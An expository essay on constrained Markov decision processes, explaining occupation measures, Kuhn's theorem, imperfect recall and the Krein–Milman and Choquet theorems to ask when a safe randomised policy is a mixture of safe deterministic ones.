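# Deterministic policies as extreme points: when a safe randomised agent is a mixture of safe deterministic ones

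## The question and the notions it uses

One can often describe an agent that makes some of its choices at random as a lottery over agents that never do. The lottery happens once, at the start, and selects a fully predictable rule that the agent follows to the end. Game theorists, statisticians and control engineers use this description because predictable rules are easier to compute with and to check. But a randomising agent can stay within a limit on expected harm even when some of the predictable agents in its lottery go well over it. The lottery is then safe only in the sense that its bad draws are rare enough. The question is when a safe randomising agent is a lottery over predictable agents that are each safe on their own.

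The usual setting is the Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step after step in a partly random environment. At each step, the agent picks one of the actions available in the current state. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem* lists five components: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of each later step. Limits on expected totals also require an initial distribution ρ, which gives the probability of starting in each state, because a policy may be within its limit from one starting state and far over it from another.

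A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, from what the agent has observed so far. A deterministic policy always picks one definite action. It is stationary if the action depends only on the current state; a deterministic policy with memory may act differently in the same state after different histories. A randomised policy picks actions by chance, with a fresh draw at each step. A mixture, by contrast, is a lottery held once, before the start, that selects a policy for the agent to follow throughout. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, point to a practical attraction of mixtures: a single initial draw is very easy to carry out. (Writers closer to game theory say "pure strategy" for a deterministic policy and "mixed strategy" for a mixture.)

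The deterministic components can matter even when the lottery as a whole does its job. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and argues that systems that must be predictable and trustworthy should follow deterministic policies. Engineers may also train a randomised policy and then switch off its randomness when they deploy it. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses the effect of doing this when the policy must stay within cost limits.

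### The occupation measure

The occupation measure of a policy lists, for each state s and action a, the expected discounted number of times the agent takes a in s:

m(s, a) = P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t. With finitely many states and actions, m is a vector with one entry for each state-action pair. The main reason for using m is that the expected discounted total of any reward r is the sum of r(s, a) m(s, a) over all the pairs. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* that the expected payoff is linear in the occupation measure but nonlinear in the policy.

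For example, suppose an operator can run a machine for another step or shut it down for good. Each run costs 1 in wear, shutting down costs nothing, and γ = 0.9. If the operator runs the machine with probability p at each step, the expected discounted cost is p/(1 − 0.9p). This is 0 at p = 0 and 10 at p = 1, but only about 0.91 at p = 1/2, well below the halfway value of 5. The expected discounted numbers of runs and shutdowns under these three policies are (0, 1), (10, 0) and roughly (0.91, 0.91). The first coordinate is the cost, and all three pairs lie on the straight line shutdowns = 1 − runs/10.

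The line comes from a conservation law. A vector m with no negative entries is the occupation measure of some policy exactly when, for every state s,

Σₐ m(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) m(s′, a′),

where the sum on the right runs over all state-action pairs (s′, a′). In words, the visits to s are the starts in s plus the discounted arrivals. For the machine this reads runs + shutdowns = 1 + 0.9 × runs, which is the line above. Since the equations are linear, the occupation measures of a finite process form a convex polytope, a flat-sided body that contains the average of any two of its points.

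We can also construct a policy from m by taking action a in state s with probability m(s, a) divided by the sum of the entries for s. (In states that the agent never reaches, the choice of action doesn't matter.) The resulting policy is always memoryless, even if the policy that produced m used memory. So an agent with memory and an agent without can have the same occupation measure, and therefore the same expected total of every reward or cost, while behaving quite differently.

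### The budget constraint

To express a safety requirement, the modeller adds a cost c(s, a) for each action in each state and requires the expected discounted total of the cost to be at most a fixed number B. In terms of the occupation measure, this budget constraint is a single linear inequality:

Σ c(s, a) m(s, a) ≤ B.

A Markov decision process with such a limit is called a constrained Markov decision process. The agent is to earn as much expected reward as it can while keeping expected cost at or below a threshold. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this definition from a 1999 textbook by Eitan Altman. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) allows any finite number of thresholds, written as lower bounds on rewards instead of upper bounds on costs.

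The modeller chooses what the cost represents. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of an industrial process whose temperature should stay below a maximum, with a high cost for every step that ends above it. If the cost is 1 on entering a forbidden state and 0 otherwise, the process ends on entering that state, and there is no discounting, the expected cost is the probability of an accident. A budget of 0.3 then allows an accident with a probability of up to 0.3.

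According to the survey, the guarantee is statistical. It keeps the average over many episodes below the threshold but does not rule out a violation in any one of them. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, describe expected-cost limits as still central to safe reinforcement learning, but they object that such limits bind only from the initial state. A policy may then behave unacceptably after certain histories, as long as low-cost trajectories offset high-cost ones. McMahan also considers stricter constraints, some requiring the total cost to stay within B on every history that can occur, and others requiring the running total never to exceed B. A limit on expected cost allows averaging, which is why a lottery can contain an unsafe component.

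The inequality cuts the polytope of occupation measures with a hyperplane, and the safe set is the part on one side. This set is also convex, so a mixture of safe policies is always safe. The difficult question is when a safe policy can be written as a mixture of safe deterministic ones.

### A puzzle with one decision

The difficulty already arises when the agent makes a single decision in a single state. One action has cost 0 and reward 0, the other has cost 1 and reward 1, and the expected cost may be at most 0.3. The reward gives the agent a reason to take the costly action. A policy is then a single number p, the probability of taking the costly action, and p is also the expected cost and the expected reward. The safe policies are those with p between 0 and 0.3.

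The best of them has p = 0.3. But there are only two deterministic policies, "never" and "always", and only "never" is safe. A lottery over safe deterministic policies can therefore only select "never", which earns nothing.

We can still write p = 0.3 as a lottery that picks "never" with probability 0.7 and "always" with probability 0.3. The lottery has the same average cost, but "always" has a cost of 1, more than three times the budget, and anyone who draws it gets an agent that is certain to take the costly action.

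A mixture can be safe even when each policy in it is unsafe, and this does not depend on the example being small. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) describes a commuter who can go to work by bicycle or by a train that a strike is likely to delay. No deterministic policy gets the commuter there within 40 time units with probability above 90% and also keeps the expected journey time below 27. A suitable mixture of two deterministic policies does both. One always takes the train, and the other tries the train twice and then switches to the bicycle.

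### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The puzzle brings together three questions:

1. Is every randomised policy a mixture of deterministic policies?
2. Is every safe policy a mixture of extreme points of the safe set (its corners, the points that are not weighted averages of two others), each of them safe?
3. Is every safe policy a mixture of safe deterministic policies?

Even if every randomised policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and every safe policy is a mixture of the corners of the safe set, it does not follow that every safe policy is a mixture of policies that are both safe and deterministic, because a corner of the safe set may itself be randomised. The first condition involves no safety constraint. The second is a geometric property of the safe set and does not depend on whether its corners are deterministic.

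This happens in the one-decision example. The policy p = 0.3 is a mixture of "never" and "always", but it is not a mixture of safe deterministic policies, because "never" is the only one. The safe set is the segment from 0 to 0.3, and every policy in it is a mixture of the two ends, both of which are safe. The budget removes the corner at 1 and creates a new one at 0.3, where the agent randomises. The corners of such constrained sets have been studied in general models only fairly recently. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, found only a few earlier results about extreme points, mostly for the set without constraints.

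The question about safe deterministic components is also incomplete until we specify which deterministic policies are admissible and what the mixture must reproduce. The answer can change with either choice. We can show this by adding a step to the example. The process now starts in state "red" with probability 0.3 or state "green" with probability 0.7. Nothing happens in either state, and both lead to the state where the agent chooses between the free action and the costly one. There is no discounting, and the budget is still 0.3. The agent we consider ignores the colour and takes the costly action with probability 0.3.

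Suppose first that the deterministic policies must be stationary. They cannot use the colour, because the agent chooses in the same state whatever the colour is. The only policies are again "never" and "always", and only "never" is safe, so the answer is no.

If deterministic policies can use memory, there are four of them, with expected costs of 0 (never take the costly action), 0.3 (take it only after red), 0.7 (only after green) and 1 (always). The policy "only after red" is safe. It also has exactly the same occupation measure as the randomising agent, because the random colour leads it to take the costly action with probability 0.3 and the free one with probability 0.7 in the deciding state. So if the mixture only has to reproduce the occupation measure, the randomising agent is a mixture of safe deterministic policies, and this one policy is enough.

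The two agents still differ. The randomising agent takes the costly action after green with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, but neither safe deterministic policy ever does, so no mixture of them does either. The answer is therefore again no if the mixture must reproduce the trajectory distribution, which is the probability of each whole history.

Gan and Mandal make a related point about memory, under a stricter constraint, using a similar process in which two starting states lead into a third. An agent that began in one starting state may incur no further expected cost, while an agent that began in the other may incur a cost of 1. A stationary policy gives the same action probabilities in the third state wherever the agent began, so it is safe only if it forgoes the reward. An agent that remembers its starting state can take the reward in the permitted case and earn γ/2 on average.

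Denardo and colleagues set out how the properties a mixture might have to reproduce are related. Policies with the same trajectory distribution have the same occupation measure, and policies with the same occupation measure have the same expected total for every reward function. The red and green example shows that policies can have the same occupation measure but different trajectory distributions. A weaker requirement than matching the occupation measure is to match the performance vector, which lists the expected totals for a fixed, finite set of rewards. In their paper on absorbing processes, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau call a class of policies sufficient if it attains every performance vector that any policy attains. Matching the performance vector is enough for someone who cares only about the expected reward and the expected cost, but the mixture must reproduce the trajectory distribution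 if it matters whether the costly action ever follows green.

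## Choosing a policy once and randomising at every step

If we ignore safety for now, mixtures of deterministic policies and policies that randomise at every step can produce the same set of trajectory distributions, as long as the agent remembers everything it has observed and done. This result is known in game theory as Kuhn's theorem. Harold Kuhn proved it for finite games in 1953, and Robert Aumann extended it in 1964 to games that may go on forever. Main and Randour state it for Markov decision processes.

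The proof uses a different construction in each direction. Both are simple enough to carry out by hand, and they show what the theorem assumes.

### From one lottery to a draw at each step

Suppose a lottery selects one of several deterministic policies, each with a given weight. Call a policy consistent with a history if it would have chosen every action that the agent took in that history. Let w(h) be the total weight of the policies consistent with the history h, and let w(h, a) be the total weight of those that are consistent with h and choose action a next. An agent that randomises at every step can imitate the lottery by taking action a after h with probability

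w(h, a) / w(h).

Along a history, each numerator cancels the next denominator, because the environment's moves do not rule out any policy. The product is therefore the total weight of the policies consistent with the whole history, which is the probability that the lottery selects one of them. Multiplying by the transition probabilities gives the history the same probability under both agents. This holds for any transition probabilities, so the two agents behave alike in every environment.

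The fraction is an application of Bayes' rule. Alexander, Quarel and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, use it to define a mixture of agents in a framework where an agent is a function from histories to action probabilities. Such a function has no internal memory to store the result of an initial draw. They picture the combined agent as guessing which of its components is in charge: it starts with the lottery's weights as its beliefs and updates them on the actions it has already taken. They prove that its expected total reward in any environment is the weighted average of the components' expected rewards. The same holds for costs, so a mixture's expected cost cannot exceed that of its worst component. An agent whose behaviour depends on the time of day falls outside the framework, because clock time is not part of the history.

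### Making every draw in advance

To go the other way, the agent makes all its random draws before the start. *Different strokes in randomised strategies* (Main and Randour, 2022) illustrates this for a single step. The agent chooses evenly between actions 1 and 2 in one state, evenly among actions 1, 2 and 3 in a second, and among the same three actions with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 in a third. For each state, we lay the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1. The boundaries fall at 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 and cut the interval into four pieces. Within each piece, every state has a single action. Between 1/3 and 1/2, for example, the agent takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the other two. Drawing one number uniformly from the interval therefore selects one of four deterministic rules and gives the actions in every state the right probabilities.

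The agent needs a fresh random number at each step, because reusing the first one would make it follow the same rule forever, which would usually change its behaviour. It can draw all the numbers before it starts, and after that its choices involve no further chance. Each sequence of numbers gives a deterministic policy, so drawing the sequence at random gives a mixture of deterministic policies. Yu (2022) represents randomised policies in this form in *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control*.

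Eugene Feinberg showed in 1996 that such a representation exists for decision processes with very general state and action spaces. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau restate the result as follows: every policy is a mixture of deterministic policies. They add that every Markov policy, meaning one that depends only on the current state and the step number, is a mixture of deterministic Markov policies.

The deterministic components may have to depend on the step number even when the original policy ignores it. The operator from the previous section runs a machine with probability 1/2 at each step until shutting it down for good. The only stationary deterministic policies are "always run" and "shut down at once". Neither runs the machine exactly once, but the operator does with probability 1/4. The mixture therefore has to use policies of the form "run n times, then shut down", with probability 1/2 for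 n = 0, 1/4 for n = 1, 1/8 for n = 2 and so on. Their discounted costs are 0, 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, rising towards 10, and the weighted average is the operator's expected cost of about 0.91.

With a budget of 1, the operator is safe, but with probability 1/4 the lottery selects a policy that exceeds the budget. No other lottery over deterministic policies has the same trajectory distribution, because the machine is deterministic and each n produces a different history. So Feinberg's theorem guarantees deterministic components but not safe ones.

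Countably many deterministic policies are enough for the machine, but an agent that tosses a fair coin at every step forever needs uncountably many, as Main and Randour point out. Suppose a single state has two actions, a and b, which both lead back to it. Each deterministic policy produces exactly one infinite sequence of actions. If the mixture selected some policy with positive probability, that policy's sequence would have at least that probability. But the coin tosses match any given sequence for k steps with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the probability of the whole sequence is 0. Every policy in the mixture must therefore have probability 0, which is impossible if the mixture is countable, because its probabilities must add up to 1.

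Nearly all of these policies also need unlimited memory. In this environment, a deterministic policy with finite memory eventually repeats a cycle of actions. Only countably many sequences do that, so the coin produces one of them with probability 0. Over a fixed number of steps, the lottery is finite but large. Twenty tosses, for example, require a separate policy for each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) sequences. If only the occupation measure has to match, an even lottery between "always a" and "always b" is enough.

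### Two visits to the same state

The difference between these two standards already appears when the agent visits a state just twice and chooses between a and b each time. Three agents might act as follows:

| Agent | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fair coins | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Even lottery over "aa" and "bb" | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Even lottery over "ab" and "ba" | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

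Each agent takes b with probability 1/2 on each visit, so they all have the same occupation measure, with or without discounting. Without discounting, each action is used once in expectation. But the probability that b occurs twice is 1/4 under the coins, 1/2 under the lottery over "aa" and "bb", and 0 under the lottery over "ab" and "ba". The agents differ in how their two choices are correlated, which the occupation measure does not record. If b costs 1, a budget on expected cost allows either all of them or none, although only the lottery over "ab" and "ba" has a cost of 1 on every run.

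Kuhn's theorem preserves these differences. Tossing an independent coin on each visit corresponds to an even lottery over all four plans. The lottery over "aa" and "bb" corresponds to an agent that tosses a coin on the first visit, remembers its action and repeats it on the second. The earlier recipe for building a memoryless policy from an occupation measure replaces all three agents with one that tosses independent coins.

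The recipe can also change the long-run outcome. For example, an even lottery between always running the machine and shutting it down at once has expected discounted numbers of runs and shutdowns of 5 and 0.5, so the recipe gives a memoryless policy that runs the machine with probability 5/5.5 = 10/11 at each step. The expected discounted cost is 5 in both cases, but the machine runs forever with probability 1/2 under the lottery and eventually shuts down with probability 1 under the memoryless policy.

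### Agents that forget

Kuhn's theorem assumes perfect recall. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) defines an agent's experience as the sequence of situations it has faced, as far as it could tell them apart, and the actions it has taken. The agent has perfect recall if any two histories it cannot now distinguish gave it the same experience. According to *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025), Kuhn's original result is that a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixture has an equivalent policy that randomises step by step. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) shows that perfect recall is necessary for this equivalence beyond finite games too.

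With some kinds of forgetting, the lottery can produce distributions that randomising at every step cannot. Suppose the agent in the two-visit example knows which visit it is on but forgets its first action. It then chooses a with probability p on the first visit and, independently, with probability q on the second. To match the lottery over "aa" and "bb", it must never produce "ab", so p(1 − q) = 0. Then p = 0 or q = 1, and in either case "aa" and "bb" cannot both have probability 1/2. The open textbook *Game Theory* (2015) gives a one-player example in which the same distribution, 1/2 on each of two outcomes and 0 on two others, cannot be produced for the same kind of reason. The lottery can produce it because the initial draw selects a policy that already coordinates the two choices, which in effect supplies some memory.

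Forgetting can also make step-by-step randomisation more powerful. The standard example is Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver. The driver has to leave a motorway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and missing both exits means a night at a motel, worth 1. At an exit, the driver cannot tell which one it is or remember having passed one. The only two deterministic plans are "exit", which earns 0, and "continue", which earns 1. A lottery over them earns an average of the two payoffs, so it earns at most 1.

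A driver who continues with probability p at each exit gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives 1.25, and the best choice, p = 2/3, gives 4/3. With p = 2/3, the driver gets home with probability 2/9. No lottery over the plans can achieve this, because neither plan leads home. The construction with advance draws fails here because the driver's two draws may come out as "continue, then exit", and a deterministic plan cannot prescribe different actions in situations that the driver can't distinguish.

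Piccione and Rubinstein call this kind of forgetting absentmindedness: the agent cannot tell a situation from an earlier one on the same path. They credit John Isbell with showing in 1957 that, without absentmindedness, some deterministic policy does at least as well as any policy that randomises at each step. Conversely, in any problem with absentmindedness, some payoffs make randomising at each step strictly better than every deterministic policy. Isbell's result concerns a single payoff with no safety constraint, so it doesn't show that an agent without absentmindedness can do without randomness under a budget.

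*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains the gain in terms of polynomials. An absent-minded agent uses the same probability several times on one path, so its expected payoff contains powers of that probability. In the paper's example, the agent faces the same choice up to three times and continues with probability p each time. It earns 10 for continuing twice and then exiting, 1 for continuing all three times, and 0 otherwise. The expected payoff is 10p² − 9p³, which reaches about 1.83 at p = 20/27, while the best deterministic plan earns 1. The paper treats simulated tests of AI agents as an application. Such tests are informative only if the agent cannot tell the simulation from the real world, which also requires it to forget whether it has acted in a simulation before.

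The driver example also started a dispute about whether the driver should stick to the plan. With p = 2/3, the driver reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first. Piccione and Rubinstein argue that a driver who arrives at an exit would naturally give probability 0.6 to its being the first. If the driver then chooses a new p for this exit and any later one, the best value is 1/3, which contradicts the plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry's *The Absent-Minded Driver* replies that the considerations at the planning and action stages differ without being inconsistent.

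A calculation with the rule that Tewolde and colleagues use supports that reply. Under this rule, the driver considers changing only the present choice and expects to follow the plan at any other exit. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit (a 1/3 chance of getting home and a 2/3 chance of the motel) and 1 at the second, or 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 on average. Exiting is also worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. The dispute does not affect the comparison between mixtures and step-by-step randomisation, since both sides can calculate the payoff of a policy fixed in advance.

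### Finite memory

Even without absentmindedness, a real agent has limited memory. In *Different strokes*, Main and Randour represent a finite-memory policy as an automaton with finitely many memory states. The automaton's initial memory state, its actions and its memory updates can each be random. If only the initial memory state is random, the policy is a lottery over finitely many deterministic finite-memory policies.

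An agent with finite memory that randomises only its actions can imitate any such lottery. For each policy in the lottery, it tracks whether the policy is still consistent with the history and, if so, which memory state that policy would be in now. If the lottery covers k initial memory states and the automaton has M memory states in total, the construction uses up to (M + 1)ᵏ memory states. When M and k are both 10, that is about 26 billion. Main and Randour prove that, for some lotteries, the number of memory states must grow exponentially.

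The converse fails. A policy that flips a fair coin at every step needs no memory, but the argument above shows that no lottery over finitely many deterministic policies reproduces it. So the lottery is the weaker of the two methods under a finite-memory restriction.

An agent with finite memory can behave in more ways by combining the two methods than by randomising its actions alone. Suppose an agent decides at the start, with probability 1/2, to choose b forever, and otherwise tosses a fair coin between a and b at every step. After k choices of b in a row, the probability that the next action is a is 1/(2(2ᵏ + 1)). This is 1/4 at the start, 1/6 after one b and about 1/2,000 after ten. It never reaches 0, yet the agent has a probability of 1/2 of never choosing a. A finite-memory agent that randomises only its actions cannot reproduce this behaviour. It has only finitely many action probabilities,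 so if a always remains possible, its probability stays above some fixed positive number and a eventually occurs with certainty. This problem does not arise in Kuhn's theorem, because the agent can remember the exact length of the run of b's.

### Partial observation

In many problems the agent receives only an observation, which may be the same in several states. A memoryless policy then gives a probability for each action after each observation. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, describe the occupation measures that such policies can attain. These measures form a polytope if the agent sees the full state, as before. Otherwise, the agent has to use the same action probabilities in states that give the same observation. Those probabilities are ratios of entries of the occupation measure m, and clearing the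 denominators gives polynomial equations instead of linear ones.

For a "blind" agent, which receives the same observation everywhere, with two actions a and b, the condition for every pair of states s and t is

m(s, a) m(t, b) = m(s, b) m(t, a).

Müller and Montúfar's *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (2022) counts (S − O)(A − 1) of these quadratic equations when each state always produces the same observation, where S, O and A are the numbers of states, observations and actions.

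The absent-minded driver is a blind agent with two states, one observation and two actions, so there is a single equation. A driver who continues with probability p does so p times in expectation at the first exit and p² times at the second. As p varies, the point (p, p²) traces the curve described by the equation, from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Lotteries over the two deterministic plans give the straight line between the same endpoints. An even lottery gives (1/2, 1/2), which is not on the curve, because a driver with p = 1/2 gives (1/2, 1/4). The attainable occupation measures therefore do not form a convex set. The line and the curve meet only at their ends, so the two methods of randomising give the same point only when no randomness is involved.

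At a point (x, y) in the picture, the driver earns 4x − 3y. On the straight line, where x = y, the payoff is x, so it is highest at the end where x is largest. The curve bends away from the line towards higher payoffs, so its best point lies between its ends. Müller and Montúfar also prove that, for a single expected reward, there is always an optimal memoryless policy that acts deterministically after every observation that reveals the state, so randomising has no such advantage there.

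The same problem arises for groups. Isbell thought of a forgetful decision maker as an organisation whose members share interests but may be unable to communicate. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) considers teams whose members act in sequence. The set of trajectory distributions is convex for a single controller who always sees the full state, but not for a team whose later members don't know everything the earlier ones knew.

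Without convexity, the average of two safe policies may not correspond to any policy the agent can follow. One remedy is to let the agent draw at the start from policies that themselves randomise. For the driver, the draw would select a value of p to use at both exits. This fills in the region between the curve and the straight line and makes the set convex. But since the curve bends throughout, no point on it is an average of other points in the region, so every point on it is an extreme point. Except for the two endpoints, which are deterministic, these extreme points all belong to drivers who randomise at each exit, even though there is no safety constraint.

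## Extreme points and the theorems of Krein–Milman and Choquet

The second of the three opening questions was whether every safe policy is a mixture of extreme points of the safe set. This is a question in convex geometry, and the theorems that answer it apply to convex sets in general, whether their points are occupation measures, trajectory distributions or points in the plane. A triangle and a disc are enough to introduce the vocabulary.

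### A triangle and a disc

If we place weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 on the corners of a filled triangle, they balance at a single point, their barycentre. In a lottery over policies, the weights are the probabilities, and the barycentre is the occupation measure (or trajectory distribution) of the mixture.

The corners are the triangle's extreme points, because no corner lies strictly between two other points of the triangle. The midpoint of a side lies between two other points, but both must be on that side. The side is therefore a face, meaning a convex subset that contains a weighted average of the triangle's points only if it contains every point with positive weight. The triangle's faces are its corners, its sides and the whole triangle. An extreme point is a face with only one point.

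A disc has no sides. Every point on its circumference is extreme, and its only faces are these single points and the whole disc.

The convex hull of a set of points consists of all weighted averages of finitely many of them. A triangle is the convex hull of its three corners, and a disc is the convex hull of its circumference, so each is the convex hull of its extreme points.

### How many extreme points an average needs

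Hermann Minkowski proved that this works for every compact convex set in three dimensions, and Ernst Steinitz extended the result to any finite number of dimensions. (In finite dimensions, a set is compact if it is bounded and contains its boundary.) By Constantin Carathéodory's theorem, any point of such a set in d dimensions is an average of at most d + 1 extreme points.

The proof goes by induction on the dimension. A set with a single point is trivial. In d dimensions, we pick an extreme point e, draw a line from e through the point x that we want to represent, and follow it until it leaves the set at some point y. Since y is on the boundary, the whole set lies on one side of some hyperplane through y. The part of the set on the hyperplane is a face of dimension at most d − 1, so by induction y is an average of at most d extreme points of that face. These are also extreme points of the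 whole set, because no average of points outside a face can land in it. And x lies between e and y, so e and those d points are enough. (The same hyperplane argument shows that e exists: any boundary point gives us a face of lower dimension, which has an extreme point by induction.)

In the triangle, a line from a corner through an interior point hits the opposite side, so the interior point is a mixture of three extreme points: that corner and the two ends of the side. In the disc, a line from a point on the circumference through an interior point hits the circumference again. Every point there is extreme, so a mixture of two extreme points is enough.

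For a discounted process with S states, all of them reachable, and A actions in each, the occupation measures have SA entries and satisfy S independent equations. Their polytope therefore has dimension S(A − 1). With 10 states and 4 actions, any policy's occupation measure is a mixture of at most 31 extreme points.

### Infinitely many dimensions

Describing the probabilities of all possible histories of an unending process usually takes infinitely many numbers, so the space of trajectory distributions is usually infinite-dimensional. Mark Krein and David Milman's 1940 theorem covers this case. It states that a compact convex set is the *closed* convex hull of its extreme points, which means that every point is a finite average of extreme points or a limit of such averages. The surrounding space has to be locally convex, a technical condition that holds for trajectory distributions. Without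 it the theorem can fail, as James Roberts showed in 1977 by constructing a compact convex set with no extreme points.

To prove the theorem, take any continuous linear function f on the set. The points where f is largest form a closed face. If this face contains two different points, some other continuous linear function takes different values at them, and the points of the face where that function is largest form a smaller closed face. A closed face that we cannot shrink any further must be a single point, so f reaches its maximum at an extreme point. If some point x lay outside the closed convex hull of the extreme points, we could choose an f that is larger at x than anywhere in the hull. But f reaches its maximum at an extreme point, which is in the hull, so this is impossible.

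The first half of the argument alone shows that if expected reward is continuous and the safe set is compact, at least one of the best safe policies is an extreme point of the safe set.

Because Krein–Milman gives the closed convex hull of the extreme points, it guarantees only that finite mixtures of them can approximate each point of the set. The extreme points of a set of all probability distributions are the point masses, as Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau recall, so for the agent that tosses a fair coin between a and b forever, they are the single infinite sequences of actions. We saw that no finite or countable lottery over these sequences equals the agent's distribution, but finite lotteries can approximate it. For each k, we can take an even lottery over the 2ᵏ sequences that choose freely between a and b for k steps and then repeat a forever. This lottery gives every event in the first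 k steps the same probability as the coin does, so the lotteries converge to the agent's distribution as k grows.

Gustave Choquet closed the gap by allowing lotteries that spread their probability continuously. A point x is the barycentre of a probability measure w if f(x) equals the average of f under w for every continuous affine function f (a linear function plus a constant). Expected cost is affine, so when it is also continuous, the lottery's average cost equals the cost of the policy it represents. Choquet's theorem, which he restates in *Le théorème de représentation intégrale dans les ensembles convexes compacts* (1960), applies to compact convex sets that are metrizable, meaning that some distance function describes which points are close together. Every point in such a set is the barycentre of a probability measure on the extreme points. The coin is the barycentre of the uniform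 measure on all sequences.

We need the distance function to make sense of "on the extreme points". A point is not extreme exactly when, for some n, it is the midpoint of two points of the set that are at least 1/n apart. For each n, these midpoints form a closed set. Removing these countably many closed sets leaves the extreme points, so the probability of drawing an extreme point is well defined.

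Krein–Milman implies a weaker representation, by a measure on the extreme points and their limits. Ebbesen (2012) notes that the two theorems are equivalent when the set of extreme points is closed, but this set need not be closed. One example is the set of infinite sequences of numbers whose squares add up to at most 1, where two sequences count as close if their early entries are close. The extreme points are the sequences whose squares add up to exactly 1. We can turn any other sequence in the set into an extreme point by changing a single entry, and the later that entry is, the closer the result is to the original. Every point of the set is therefore a limit of extreme points, so the measure could put all its weight on the point we wanted to represent, which makes the representation trivial.

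Choquet credits Bishop and de Leeuw (1959), in *The representations of linear functionals by measures on sets of extreme points*, with a simpler proof and a weaker version for sets that are not metrizable. In such a set, the extreme points may be so irregular that the probability of drawing one is undefined. Bishop and de Leeuw's measure instead gives probability 0 to every Baire set that contains no extreme points. (The Baire sets are those we can build, in countably many steps, from conditions on the values of continuous functions.)

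### When there is only one lottery

In finite dimensions, every point has exactly one representation by extreme points if and only if the set is a simplex, such as a segment, triangle or tetrahedron. A simplex in d dimensions has d + 1 corners. A square has four corners rather than three, and its centre has more than one representation. An equal lottery over either pair of opposite corners gives the centre, as does any mixture of those two lotteries.

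A randomised policy can be a mixture of deterministic policies in more than one way, which matters for safety. Suppose a process starts in "red" or "green" with probability 1/2 each, the agent chooses a or b once, and the process ends. A policy is given by the probabilities of choosing b after red and after green, so the policies form a square whose corners are the four deterministic policies. The policy at the centre chooses a or b with equal probability whatever the colour. It is an equal mixture of "always a" and "always b", and also of "b only after red" and "b only after green". Both mixtures give the same distribution over trajectories as the original policy, because the agent sees only one colour in each run.

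If b costs 1 and the budget is 1/2, "always b" is unsafe, but both policies in the other lottery cost exactly 1/2 and are safe. So a policy that has a lottery with an unsafe component may also have a lottery over safe policies. To prove that it has none, we have to rule out every lottery, which we could do for the machine only because its lottery was unique. In this example, the budget cuts the square along a diagonal, and in the triangle that remains the centre has only the safe lottery.

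Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove that, in general models, if the smallest face containing an occupation measure has dimension p, then p + 1 extreme points are enough to represent it. They also state the converse, which is false. A mixture of p + 1 extreme points need not lie in a face of dimension at most p. For example, the centre of the square is a mixture of two opposite corners, but the smallest face that contains it is the whole square, which has dimension 2.

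In infinite dimensions, the sets with unique representations are called Choquet simplices. The set of all probability distributions over action sequences is one, because the only way to build a distribution from single sequences is to draw each sequence with the probability that the distribution gives it. Choquet and Meyer (1963), in *Existence et unicité des représentations intégrales dans les convexes compacts quelconques*, treat existence and uniqueness for arbitrary compact convex sets. They note that an ordering of measures introduced by Bishop and de Leeuw is useful. One measure ranks above another if it gives every continuous convex function at least as large an average, so its weight lies further out. In a Choquet simplex, each point has exactly one representing measure that no other outranks.

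### What this gives for a safe set

The answer to the second question is yes if the safe set is convex, compact and metrizable. By Choquet's theorem, every safe policy is then a mixture of extreme points of the safe set. These extreme points belong to the safe set, so each satisfies the constraint on its own.

But neither theorem implies that the extreme points are deterministic. If we lower the budget in the red and green example to 0.3, the two probabilities of b may add up to at most 0.6. The safe set is now a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6). An agent that takes b with probability 0.3 after either colour is an even lottery over two safe policies, one that takes b with probability 0.6 after red and never after green, and one that does the reverse. Both have an expected cost of exactly 0.3, and both still randomise. (Dubins' theorem limits how many of the original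 corners go into each new one.)

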